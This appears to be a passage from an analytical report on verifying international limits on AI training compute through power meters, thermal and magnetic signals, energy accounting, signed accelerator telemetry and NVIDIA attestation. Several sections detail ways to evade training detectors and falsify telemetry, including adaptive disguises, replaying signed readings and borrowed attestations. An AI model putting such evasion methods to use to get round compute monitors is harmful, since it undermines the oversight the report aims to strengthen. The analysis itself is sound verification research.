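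Of eight ways to hide the training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. The strongest form hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the detector caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, models trained with this much variation needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same quality.

These results are encouraging for such a cheap meter, but nobody has yet confirmed them in a real data centre. The meter would also react to other equipment with a similar rhythm. State A could install batteries to smooth its power draw, and Kimpson and colleagues accept that large enough batteries would erase the signal.

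They also assumed that the training run is the building's main job, making up 90% of the computing load in the standard case and at least 20% in a variation. A hidden run on 2,000 of State A's 100,000 accelerators would make up only about 2%, so State B would probably need meters on individual racks or accelerators to find it.

### What heat adds

A thermometer registers a change in power draw late and loses most of the detail, because the chip and its heat sink have to warm up first. When an accelerator goes from idle to a constant load, its temperature after t seconds has risen by about

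ΔT × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where ΔT is the final rise and τ is the time constant, the time it takes to complete 63% of that rise. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) reports time constants of 20 and 45 seconds for two tasks on an Apple M5 laptop chip. In a simulation of a GPU in *Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025), the temperature rose steeply for about 10 seconds and then levelled off.

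The faster of the two laptop tasks eventually heated the chip by 41 °C. With these values, a program that alternated between full load and idle every half second would change the temperature by only about half a degree. A 37-millisecond dip, like the optimizer update described above, would change it by less than 0.1 °C.

A temperature sensor on the chip registers some faster changes. Masti, Rai and colleagues (2015), in *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms*, found that an Intel processor core warmed by 5 °C in the first 25 milliseconds of heavy work. Warming by another 3 °C took much longer, and the core took about 11 seconds to cool completely after the work ended. They used the temperature to send messages between programs at a rate of at most 12.5 bits per second.

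Slow measurements can still identify a program that runs for minutes. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded the power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40 seven times per second, for 120 seconds at a time. The temperature rose in steps, and faster for larger models. From both signals, a neural network identified which of four families a language model belonged to with an average accuracy of 89%. Within two of the families, it also determined the number of layers or attention heads (parallel units within a layer) without error. However, the network only had to choose among eight known models, and the GPU cooled to 28 °C before each recording. State B would have to identify models it has never encountered, on accelerators that are always warm.

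Temperature is a weaker signal than power draw for identifying workloads. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) tried to tell eight tasks apart on a workstation with an Intel processor and a Blackwell GPU. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.13, temperature alone scored 0.73, and adding clock speed and power raised the score to 0.96. In a separate test with four GPU tasks, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.58 when another job ran on the GPU at the same time. That drop is a serious problem for State B, because hidden training may well share an accelerator with declared inference.

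Temperature is least useful for identifying a workload when the chip is working hardest. *Hot Pixels* (2023) ran six simple programs on an Apple M1. Most had distinct temperature curves at first, but once the chip slowed down to avoid overheating, nearly all settled at indistinguishable temperatures.

Chaudhuri et al. used the chips' own sensors, as did Aaryan and Zhou, but State B would have no reason to trust those sensors. A thermometer on the heat sink or in the cooling water would be independent of the chip, but it would respond even more slowly, so it would be most useful for checking average power over several minutes.

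### Magnetic fields

The Rogowski coil is a magnetic sensor, but it only responds to the current in the cable. A probe close to the chip picks up much more. Horvath and colleagues held one directly above the bare die of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, and took 20 billion samples per second. They extracted weights of a small neural network from the activity of the chip's matrix-multiplication units. They also detected signals from an RTX 4090 graphics card one metre away, through glass.

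State B would find such a probe difficult to use in a full rack, where many accelerators radiate at once and metal covers interfere with the signal. State A would also have good reason to refuse a sensor that might reveal its weights. State A could more easily accept the coil on the supply cable, because Gargiulo and Kulp's detector still works at 38,000 samples per second, about 500,000 times slower than the probe. State A could therefore insist on a filter that removes everything above 20 kHz. However, this would remove the higher frequencies that the added rule for LoRA uses to distinguish an optimizer update from an idle chip.

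## Energy use as an upper limit on computation

State B can use a power fingerprint to help tell what kind of work an accelerator is doing, and total energy as evidence of how much work it did. Every operation uses some energy, so a chip can't calculate more than its electricity supply allows, however State A disguises the work. To use this limit, State B has to know how little energy an operation can take. On one NVIDIA chip, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending on what the chip was calculating.

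### From joules to operations

Suppose an accelerator consumes E joules over some period. The number of operations it did, N, is then limited by

N ≤ E / c

An operation is one addition or one multiplication. E is the total electrical energy that entered the chip, and c is the least energy the chip can use for one operation, across all input numbers and all the ways State A could configure it.

State A's accelerators are supposed to be busy, so State B mainly wants to know how much work could be hidden beside the declared work. The energy has three parts:

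E = E₀ + c₁N₁ + c₂N₂

E₀ is the idle energy, which the chip uses just by being switched on. N₁ is the number of declared operations and c₁ their average cost, while N₂ and c₂ are the same for hidden operations. Solving for the hidden operations gives

N₂ = (E − E₀ − c₁N₁) / c₂

State B measures E and takes N₁ from State A's declaration. It doesn't know E₀, c₁ or c₂, so it assumes the lowest possible value for each. A lower idle energy or cheaper declared work leaves more energy for hidden work, and a lower c₂ turns that energy into more operations. The result is an upper limit:

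hidden operations ≤ (measured energy − minimum idle energy − minimum energy of declared work) / least energy per operation

The limit holds only if all the electricity passes through the meter, so an unmetered cable or generator would make it invalid. The declared work must also have taken place, because otherwise the energy set aside for it could have been used for something else. State B can check that the work took place by recomputing it.

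The Rogowski coil that Gargiulo and Kulp used can't measure E, because it has no response to direct current.

### An H100 with 68 watts unexplained

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the H100's published figures of 700 watts and 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is about 1.4 trillion operations per joule, or 0.71 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. At full speed, the chip would do 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

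Suppose State B's meter shows that an H100 drew an average of 492 watts over a day. The chip needs at least 70 watts when idle. State A declares 500 trillion operations per second, which take at least 354 watts at 0.71 picojoules each. That leaves 68 watts unexplained, enough for 96 trillion hidden operations per second, or about 10% of the chip's capacity. If the declared work never took place, hidden operations could use 60% of the chip's capacity.

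Across 100,000 accelerators, 6.8 megawatts would be unexplained, enough for State A to hide the work of about 9,700 H100s. Even if it used this capacity no more efficiently than DeepSeek did, it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's 56-day training run in about 12 days.

This calculation contains an error in State A's favour. The 0.71 picojoules per operation comes from the chip's total power, which includes the 70 watts of idle power that State B has already subtracted. Without that idle power, each operation uses 0.64 picojoules. The declared work then needs only 318 watts, which leaves 104 watts unexplained and raises the hidden share to 16%. A 10% reduction in the assumed energy per operation has raised the hidden share by more than half, because the unexplained power is a fairly small difference between large numbers.

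### Matching declared work to the total

Baker and colleagues call this kind of check compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adopts the term for proving that declared workloads add up to the full capacity of a developer's data centres and that none of them contributed to a prohibited training run. Baker and colleagues would estimate the total with analogue sensors such as power meters. One of their methods uses energy:

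total operations = ∫ P(t) × η(t) dt

P(t) is the power draw at time t, and η(t) is the number of operations per joule. η varies with the type of work, the temperature, the cooling and the wear on the chip, so State B can't calculate the number of operations by multiplying the total energy by a constant. Baker and colleagues expect that State B may get only a set of possible counts, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was doing inference.

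State A could exploit such a menu. In their example, one server uses enough energy for 100 units of job X or 200 of job Y, and a second server uses enough for 200 of X or 100 of Y. State A declares 100 units of X on the first server and 100 of Y on the second, but runs Y on the first and X on the second, and so gets 200 units of each. State B can prevent this by rejecting any declaration where swapping the jobs between the servers would have produced more of both.

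In another of their methods, State B uses the power draw only to establish when an accelerator was active, and assumes that the declared work ran at the best achievable speed. For example, if State A declared 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations for one H100, and the best achievable speed for that work was 40% of the published peak, the declared work would account for 12 hours. If the chip was active for 20 hours, the other 8 would be unexplained. This method does not require the energy per operation, but it does require the best achievable speed, which is also hard to know. Baker and colleagues report that accelerators run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of their peak.

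Both methods can make an honest operator look guilty. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports training runs on NVIDIA's B300 that reached only 31% to 40% of the chip's published 16-bit peak. Suppose an honest H100 draws 600 watts while running at 40% of its peak. At 0.71 picojoules per operation, its work takes 280 watts and idling takes 70. The other 250 watts would be enough to run hidden computation at 36% of the chip's peak, even though the operator is hiding none. The upper limit is still correct, but it would give State B little basis for accusing State A. Baker and colleagues suggest that State B could help State A run its work more efficiently, which would also lower State A's electricity bill.

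Some of the gap comes from work the chip does twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results in the forward pass and recalculates them for the backward pass. In one test with Olmo-core, this reduced training speed by about a fifth. If State A declared a run of 10²⁵ operations and its chips repeated a fifth of them, they would execute 1.2 × 10²⁵. State A would have to declare the repeated operations too, or State B would mistake them for hidden work. Inference normally doesn't repeat work, so Baker and colleagues expect energy accounting to be easier there.

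### The physical minimum

State B would ideally use a minimum that holds for every chip, including one with circuits it has never seen. Physics provides one in Landauer's principle: erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The principle applies to irreversible logic, whose inputs cannot be reconstructed from its output. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the only way around the limit is reversible computation on special circuits that recover their energy. Ho and colleagues note that today's chips are irreversible and that making them reversible would require a substantial redesign.

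Landauer's limit is far too loose to help State B. If each operation erased one bit, 68 watts would be enough for 2.4 × 10²² operations per second, about 24 million times an H100's full speed. A 16-bit multiplication erases more than one bit, but even at 1,000 bits per operation, the limit would be 24,000 times the H100's speed.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how efficient a conventional chip could ever become, including the extra energy transistors need to work reliably and the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Their central estimate is about 200 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as an H100, uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way. State A could use such a chip to do the work of 20 H100s with 68 watts. No existing accelerator is nearly that efficient, so State B would have to rely on measurements of real chips and accept some risk that an undisclosed circuit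 is more efficient than those.

### Why the cost of an operation varies

The most detailed measurements come from Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They repeatedly multiplied matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers on an NVIDIA A100, the predecessor of the H100. Each matrix multiplication takes about 17 billion operations whatever the matrices contain, so they could calculate the energy per operation from the measured energy. Across 60 combinations of settings, the average ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation.

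The number format made the largest difference. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers typically reduced the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits. An H100 can do 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate. If it still draws 700 watts at that speed, the 68 unexplained watts could power 192 trillion 8-bit operations per second instead of 96 trillion 16-bit ones. An agreement that limits operations therefore has to specify how to count operations in each format.

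Energy use also depends on the values being multiplied. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports that an A100's power draw varied by up to 67% when only the values in the matrices changed. A circuit uses most energy when its bits flip, and multiplying zeros flips very few. Kimpson and colleagues found that the values requiring the most energy typically used 1.88 times as much as those requiring the least. Random numbers resembling real AI data used about as much energy as a pattern designed to flip every bit, so State A would need unusual data, such as matrices full of zeros, to do its declared work with much less energy.

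Voltage has a similar effect. Switching power is α × C × V² × f, and the number of operations per second is also proportional to the clock frequency f, so the energy per operation depends on the voltage V but not directly on f. A chip with a slower clock can run at a lower voltage and so use less energy per operation. If State A can vary the voltage by 10% either way, the energy per operation can change by a factor of (1.1 / 0.9)², or about 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues took this figure from general knowledge of such chips because they could not control the A100's clock.

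State B would also need new measurements for each generation of accelerators. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that the energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years. A minimum energy per operation measured on a chip three years older would be about twice the correct value, so State B would underestimate the hidden work.

### Idle power, meters and cooling

An idle chip doesn't always draw the same power. The A100 drew 63 watts before any program had started and 96 watts just after heavy work, and an energy meter can't show which state the chip is in. With a meter tolerance of 5%, the uncertainty about idle power is 41 watts.

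To find out how much hidden computation 41 watts could power, Kimpson and colleagues directly measured how much energy use rose as they added multiplications to a ten-second period. Measuring the increase keeps idle power out of the result. The operations that used the least energy, 8-bit multiplications of zeros, took at least 0.51 picojoules each. At that rate, 41 watts is enough for 81 trillion operations per second, or 26% of the A100's published 16-bit speed.

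The 5% tolerance is an assumption based on NVIDIA's documentation for much older chips, because the company publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter. Kimpson and colleagues used that counter for their measurements, but State B would need its own meter.

Timing can cause much larger errors. *FinGraV* (2024) found that a GPU's power readings, averaged over one millisecond, could misstate the energy of a short matrix multiplication by 80% and that of a longer one by 20%. A meter that adds up energy continuously all day largely avoids this problem, but calibration errors remain. In the example with 492 watts per H100, a 1% error across State A's data centre corresponds to the capacity of about 700 accelerators. Independent errors in 100,000 separate meters would mostly cancel out, but an error shared by a whole production batch would add up across the batch.

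Power supplies lose energy when they convert electricity to the voltages that chips need, and fans and pumps use more. State B has to subtract all this if it measures outside the server. Kimpson and colleagues expect these losses to loosen the limit but did not measure them. If State B's estimate of the losses were uncertain by two percentage points, State A could hide about 1,400 H100s' worth of work. The weather also has an effect. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

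Measuring the power supplied to each chip avoids most of these corrections. Baker and colleagues point out that this may require altering the servers to fit thousands of devices between chips and power supplies, whereas a few ordinary electricity meters could cover the whole building.

### How much one accelerator could hide

These uncertainties combine. State B can object only if an accelerator uses more energy than any honest explanation allows. State A can therefore run its declared work as cheaply as possible and use the savings for hidden work:

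hidden operations ≤ ((highest − lowest cost of a declared operation) × declared operations + uncertainty in idle energy) / least energy per operation

Declaring more work lets State A hide more energy use but leaves less time for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues calculated where these energy and time limits meet for an A100 whose declared work is 16-bit and uses 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity and the hidden work could take up 116%. The total can exceed 100% because the hidden operations are 8-bit and run twice as fast.

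Probably no real program could reach this figure, since it assumes the lowest idle power and the least energy-intensive declared and hidden work all at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran a cheating schedule that passed the energy test while hiding work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The most State A could hide on an A100 is therefore between 41% and 116% of capacity, which is far too much for State B to rely on energy measurements alone.

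More information lowers the limit considerably. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| What State B knows or assumes | Most that could be hidden, as a share of the chip's 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work used 16-bit numbers | 116% |
| What the declared work costs, from rerunning it | 34% |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a tested AI model | 7.1% |
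| The chip was never in its lowest idle state | 5.9% |

Rerunning the work helps only if State B also knows the chip's clock speed and voltage. Without those values, the limit stays at about 100%, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for observing them. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock frequency, from which State B could infer the voltage. The 34% figure also assumes that State B's hardware closely matches State A's. With accelerators from a different manufacturer, it might be 54%.

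The third row gives the largest improvement, but there is little evidence for it. Kimpson and colleagues tested one layer of a language model in two configurations, on real text, and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. Other kinds of useful work may well use less energy per operation.

State B could instead assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, which would lower the 116% to 66%. Kimpson and colleagues think this reasonable for frontier training, because they do not consider training with 8-bit integers viable. But newer chips also support 8-bit floating-point numbers, and *Supercharging Olmo-core* used such a format in part of the training of its two largest models.

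Even 5.9% hidden capacity on each of State A's 100,000 accelerators would add up to the capacity of 5,900 accelerators. Kimpson and colleagues do not give a limit for a whole cluster, because State A can choose how to divide the declared work among its chips.

### Whether training gives itself away

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that energy is a basic constraint on disguising training. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens should take about three times as much energy as inference. They acknowledge that a state hiding its training could still shift its energy use around or train less.

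That exception covers the case State B most needs to detect. Training on one million tokens takes about as many operations as inference on three million. If State A trains on one million tokens and declares three million tokens of inference, the energy total may match the declaration, because energy use limits the amount of computation but measuring it doesn't distinguish training from inference. State B would have to check that the three million tokens exist. Once it has, the general limit on hidden operations already covers hidden training.

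The factor of three also leaves out the energy needed to move data. For the model with 4 billion weights, generating a token takes about 8 billion operations, or 6 millijoules at 0.71 picojoules each, and training on a token takes three times as much, about 17 millijoules. But to generate a token for a single user, the chip also has to read all 8 gigabytes of weights from memory. This takes about 320 millijoules, using the figure of about 5 picojoules per bit that Ho and colleagues give for ordinary memory chips. Generating one token could therefore use almost 20 times as much energy as training on one, because in training each read of the weights is shared across thousands of tokens.

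If the chip serves 100 users at once, they share each read, and the energy per generated token falls to about 9 millijoules. State A could claim to serve users one at a time, actually serve them in large groups, and use the saved energy for training. State B can guard against this by assuming all declared inference ran in large groups. But an operator who really serves users one at a time, perhaps because they need fast answers, would then have a lot of unexplained energy use despite doing no hidden work.

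## Signed telemetry from the accelerator

To measure power from outside, State B has to buy, install and protect a sensor for every accelerator. The accelerators already measure their own power draw, temperature and activity, and State B could collect these readings at almost no cost. The readings are detailed enough to reveal most training runs, but they come from hardware that State B distrusts and pass through software that State A controls.

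### What honest readings reveal

NVIDIA's chips provide measurements of their own operation through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which administrators use to spot overheating or idle hardware. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these measurements once a second: how busy the processing units and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data rates into and out of the chip over PCIe. None of these contains weights, training data or code, so State A would have little commercial reason to withhold them.

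Reading the counters doesn't measurably slow the accelerator. WAVE, an earlier system that Rahman and Tajdari cite, recognises inference workloads with a profiler, a tool for examining programs in detail. The profiler makes the workloads take 13 to 54 times as long.

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. Training accounted for 867 runs, and 421 of those were disguised. Another 352 runs were inference. In the remaining 185, the GPU did other work, such as cryptocurrency mining or video rendering, or was idle. The largest model they trained had 70 billion weights, far more than in either coil study.

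The software cuts each run into 30-second windows and reduces each window to 166 numbers. Most are simple statistics, such as the average and range of one counter. Others measure whether a counter follows a repeating pattern, or how quickly memory fills at the start. A random forest then uses these numbers to predict whether the accelerator was training.

The classifier needs to track how the counters change over time, because a single reading would not reliably distinguish training from other work. In a separate test, Rahman and Tajdari measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic on an H100 in 286 set-ups without training. In 101 of them, the ratio was in the range typical of training.

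It labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly across the whole collection. Rahman and Tajdari tested it on runs left out of its training data, but that data usually included other runs with the same disguise, so the 98.2% does not measure how well it would handle a disguise that State A has just invented.

The classifier also labelled about 3% of the windows without training as training. If all of State A's 100,000 accelerators were doing honest inference, about 3,000 of them would be wrongly flagged at any moment, which is more than DeepSeek used to train V3. State B could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more training.

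The classifier worked well on GPU models it had not been trained on. Whenever Rahman and Tajdari tested it on undisguised work on one of the nine models after training it on the other eight, its accuracy was above 99%. However, they never tested a server that answers many users at once, which is what State A says its accelerators do all day.

### Disguises the classifier had not seen

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to defeat the current classifier and then retrained it on those disguises. This produced 20 families of disguise. The early ones changed how busy the chip appeared. Later ones imitated cryptocurrency mining, mixed training with inference, or spread training over up to eight GPUs.

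The classifier always recognised disguises it had been trained on. To see whether it could detect new ones, Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on that family. The table shows the families that were hardest to detect and those that used several GPUs.

| Disguise | Detected after learning only from ordinary work | Detected after also learning from other disguises |
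|---|---|---|
| Keeping the chip lightly loaded | 11% | 59% |
| Steering the load with a control loop | 0% | 80% |
| Mixing training with 2 to 20 times as much inference | 52–60% | 87% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs (four families) | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Full fine-tuning by an attacker who knew the classifier | not tested | 87% |
| LoRA by an attacker who knew the classifier | not tested | 43% |

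The average was 95.2% for the 18 families whose designer did not use the classifier's internals, and 92.2% for all 20.

An attacker who knows the classifier can design precise tricks to evade it. One version of the classifier used information from five-second windows, so the attacker split four seconds of training evenly across the boundary between two windows. Each window then contained only two seconds of training and looked mostly like other work. In another trick, the attacker ran a copy of the classifier alongside the training, continued training while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%, and switched to other work when it rose. Such tricks escaped detection up to 94% of the time until Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier.

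They describe this as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. With a monitoring module, it could be the normal situation, because State A will want to inspect the module, including any classifier inside it, before allowing it into the data centre. State B could avoid this by running the classifier at home and having the module send only the readings.

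The averages also give every family equal weight, whereas State A would choose whichever disguise worked best. LoRA mixed with inference was the hardest disguise to detect with Gargiulo and Kulp's coil too. The multi-GPU families, which are closer to frontier training, hardly ever escaped detection, but this is less certain to hold for thousands of accelerators. Rahman and Tajdari also wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework, while State A's engineers could write lower-level code that controls the chip more precisely.

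Rahman and Tajdari argue that diluting training with other work is too expensive at frontier scale. That is doubtful for State A, whose accelerators have to do inference anyway. Suppose an accelerator runs 20 batches of inference for every training batch of the same size. If a training batch takes three times as much computation as an inference batch, training gets 3/23 of the total, or about 13%. Across State A's data centre, that is equivalent to about 13,000 accelerators doing nothing but training.

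### Three guarantees

In all of these tests, the counters reported what the hardware measured, and none of the disguises altered a reading. Rahman and Tajdari consider this realistic for a customer who rents GPUs, because the cloud company controls the server and can read the counters itself. For an owner who wants to deceive an outside regulator, they say that their result depends on three hardware guarantees:

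1. The monitoring program gets the counters by a route that the owner cannot tamper with.
2. A key rooted in the hardware signs the readings, so that nobody can substitute other readings on the way or send old ones again.
3. The monitoring program and its classifier are the approved versions. Otherwise, the owner could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

A separate module could provide the third guarantee, because State B can inspect the module and run the monitoring program on it. The module could help with the second by checking signatures and requesting fresh readings. But it cannot provide the first, because the readings originate inside the accelerator. Rahman and Tajdari suggest protecting the readings' path inside the accelerator with a secure area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, or with firmware that the chip verifies at startup. In either case, State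 B would have to trust the accelerator's manufacturer.

### One reading on its way to State B

Suppose an accelerator draws 650 watts while it trains a forbidden model, and State A wants State B to see 350.

A power sensor first turns the current into a digital value. The manufacturer could have designed the sensor to report values that are too low. State A could also open the server and route some of the current around the sensor.

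Firmware inside the accelerator then converts the value into watts. State A cannot easily replace this firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, a security processor on the H100 checks NVIDIA's signature on the main control processor's firmware before starting it. But NVIDIA can sign any firmware, and this firmware comes with the driver software, so NVIDIA could use an ordinary update to make accelerators report false readings, without making new chips.

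Next, the driver passes the reading to NVML on State A's server, where an administrator with full rights can change a reading of 650 to 350. This is the easiest place to cheat, and it requires no help from NVIDIA.

The module could try to bypass the driver by reading the accelerator's internal registers over PCIe. However, NVIDIA does not document most of these registers, and in confidential computing mode the chip hides nearly all of them. When Gu and colleagues read an H100's whole register space in this mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero.

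State B can detect a change made in the driver only if the accelerator signs the reading before the driver receives it. A digital signature is a number that the chip computes from the message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing 650 to 350 would make the check fail. The driver could then only delay or discard the reading.

NVIDIA's chips already have suitable keys. At startup, each chip derives an attestation key from its unique fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses that key to sign reports. Different firmware would produce a different key.

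This protects the reading from State A but not from the manufacturer, NVIDIA. NVIDIA could have kept a copy of the fused secret, or it could issue a certificate for a key that exists only in a computer program. State B could not detect either from the signature, which would be valid.

A reading with a valid signature can also be out of date. State A could record a week of signed readings while its accelerators were doing inference, then send them again during a training run. The module prevents this by sending a new random number with each request, which the accelerator has to include in what it signs. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation tool shows such a number in the GPU's evidence. The tool also accepts evidence from a saved file, so a verifier that did not check the number could accept an old report.

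The random number proves that the signature is newer than the request, but the firmware could still put an old wattage into the new message. The random number also doesn't prove that the right accelerator answered. State A could forward the request to an idle accelerator in another room, which would sign an accurate, low reading of its own power. The module therefore needs a record of which device key belongs to the accelerator it is watching.

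Finally, the module checks the signature, the random number and the certificates that link the attestation key to NVIDIA. The system that Gu and colleagues examined uses five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier replaces the last one, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a complete set of matching certificates.

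The verifier also uses one NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked and another to get the list of approved firmware measurements. Using a different company's attestation service does not necessarily remove this dependence on NVIDIA. Intel's, for example, forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service for checking and returns an error if that service is unavailable.

### What NVIDIA's attestation covers

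NVIDIA built these keys so that customers who rent GPUs in somebody else's data centre can check that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware before sending it any secrets.

The GPU signs a report containing 64 records, each holding a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block gives the driver and firmware versions. The verifier compares the hashes with NVIDIA's approved values, and a mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. The sample result in NVIDIA's *Introduction* lists the device type, the driver version and whether secure boot was active.

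These records do not cover what the accelerator does afterwards. They contain no utilisation, power draw or operation count, and they do not identify the AI model in memory. An accelerator could provide the same measurements before and after a month of forbidden training, and State B would correctly conclude both times that it was a genuine H100 with approved firmware.

NVIDIA could extend the signature to the NVML counters, since the keys already exist and nine numbers a second are very little data. But State B would find it hard to confirm that the extension worked as described, because most of the relevant firmware is secret. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the system from patents, published driver code and intercepted messages. They could not be sure which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents.

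They also found a weakness in how the driver communicates with the GPU's control processor in confidential computing mode. The contents of commands are encrypted, but some of the data used to manage them is not, so someone who controls the server could alter that data to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Missing readings should therefore count as suspicious here too.

### A borrowed attestation

In October 2025, TEE.fail showed how to extract secret keys from server processors. With those keys, an attacker could use a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU to vouch for a different machine that lacked the protection the customer expected.

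The keys of the server's CPU matter because NVIDIA's confidential computing mode needs a protected virtual machine on the CPU. This virtual machine holds the customer's data before the data goes to the GPU, and it has full rights to configure the GPU. The customer therefore relies on evidence from both chips. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection. In the TEE.fail case, the GPU's signature was real, but the customer could no longer rely on it to know where the work would run.

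The chip vendors replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. This limit is reasonable for many cloud customers, because the cloud company has guards and a reputation to protect, and its staff would have to tamper with the hardware unnoticed. State A, however, owns the building, employs the guards and may have years to work on the machines, so State B would be relying on the keys in the circumstances that the vendors exclude.

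### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already collects telemetry from many GPUs through its Fleet Intelligence service. Operators install a small program, called an agent, on their servers. According to NVIDIA, the agent gathers data on power, temperature, utilisation, errors, NVLink and the network, and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. Operators can then look for faults and idle hardware on a dashboard. The service is free, and NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that operators can check what it sends.

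The agent also obtains signed integrity evidence from the GPU, once a day or on demand. NVIDIA's attestation service checks it and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA describes signing only this evidence, not the stream of power and utilisation readings.

Fleet Intelligence was optional when NVIDIA first announced it, and the company stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the software for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI hardware) outside the United States. The requirement is meant to help combat smuggling by letting these companies verify the identity and location of their products in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls.

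In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expects NVIDIA's new compliance measures to matter particularly for its partners in Malaysia and Singapore. Fleet Intelligence so far covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in a count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten.

The service uses server telemetry and communication delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond cannot be more than 150 kilometres away. A slow answer is less informative, since the chip may be distant or the network may be busy.

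In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who had studied five kinds of location check with two colleagues at the research centre CSET. Their criteria were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing checks, which measure how long signals take to travel between a chip and trusted servers, met all four. Inventory management software was not secure enough. Fleet Intelligence has features of both inventory software and timing checks, so its value against smugglers depends a lot on how well NVIDIA has protected the timing measurements.

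The telemetry itself is easier to falsify. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide tells the operator to install the agent with full administrator rights. With those rights, the operator could modify the published code and send invented readings. The daily integrity check would not reveal a false wattage, though it might expose a false GPU identity. The check is also available only on Blackwell and newer chips, so H100s run the agent without it.

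The service would need other changes before State B could use it to look for training. Sending data outside the server is optional, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture* document, and the operator chooses how often the agent collects readings. In one example configuration from NVIDIA, the agent collects them every two minutes and leaves out one group of measurements. Rahman and Tajdari collected readings 120 times as often. At NVIDIA's two-minute interval, one of their 30-second windows would contain at most one reading.

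Fleet Intelligence suits a government that trusts NVIDIA and suspects the operator. The operator has to trust that the agent collects no more than it should, and the US government has to trust NVIDIA's cloud and its verdicts. State B could not rely on the service if it suspected NVIDIA of helping State A, because NVIDIA makes the chip, issues its certificate, defines the approved firmware and checks the result. The service is also limited to monitoring, and Tom's Hardware points out that NVIDIA could not use it to switch off a smuggled GPU.

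### An authentic reading and a true one

Signatures and random numbers can establish that a reading is authentic, meaning that it came from the expected chip in answer to the latest request and nobody changed it on the way. They cannot establish that the reading is true, meaning that it matches what the chip did.

An authentic reading can be wrong even if nobody is cheating, because sensors can be inaccurate. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall socket, on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 graphics card. They collected 13,571 pairs of readings. In the 3,698 pairs from undisguised work, each additional watt that NVML reported corresponded to an average of 0.97 additional watts at the socket, so the sensor tracked changes in power draw quite well.

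Individual pairs typically deviated from this relationship by 38 watts. Some of that came from the rest of the computer, so the sensor's own error could be much smaller. If an H100's reading were always 38 watts too low, State A could use the unreported power for hidden work equal to about 5% of the chip's capacity, at 0.71 picojoules per operation. Measurements from one desktop card do not establish how accurate the sensors in data-centre accelerators are.

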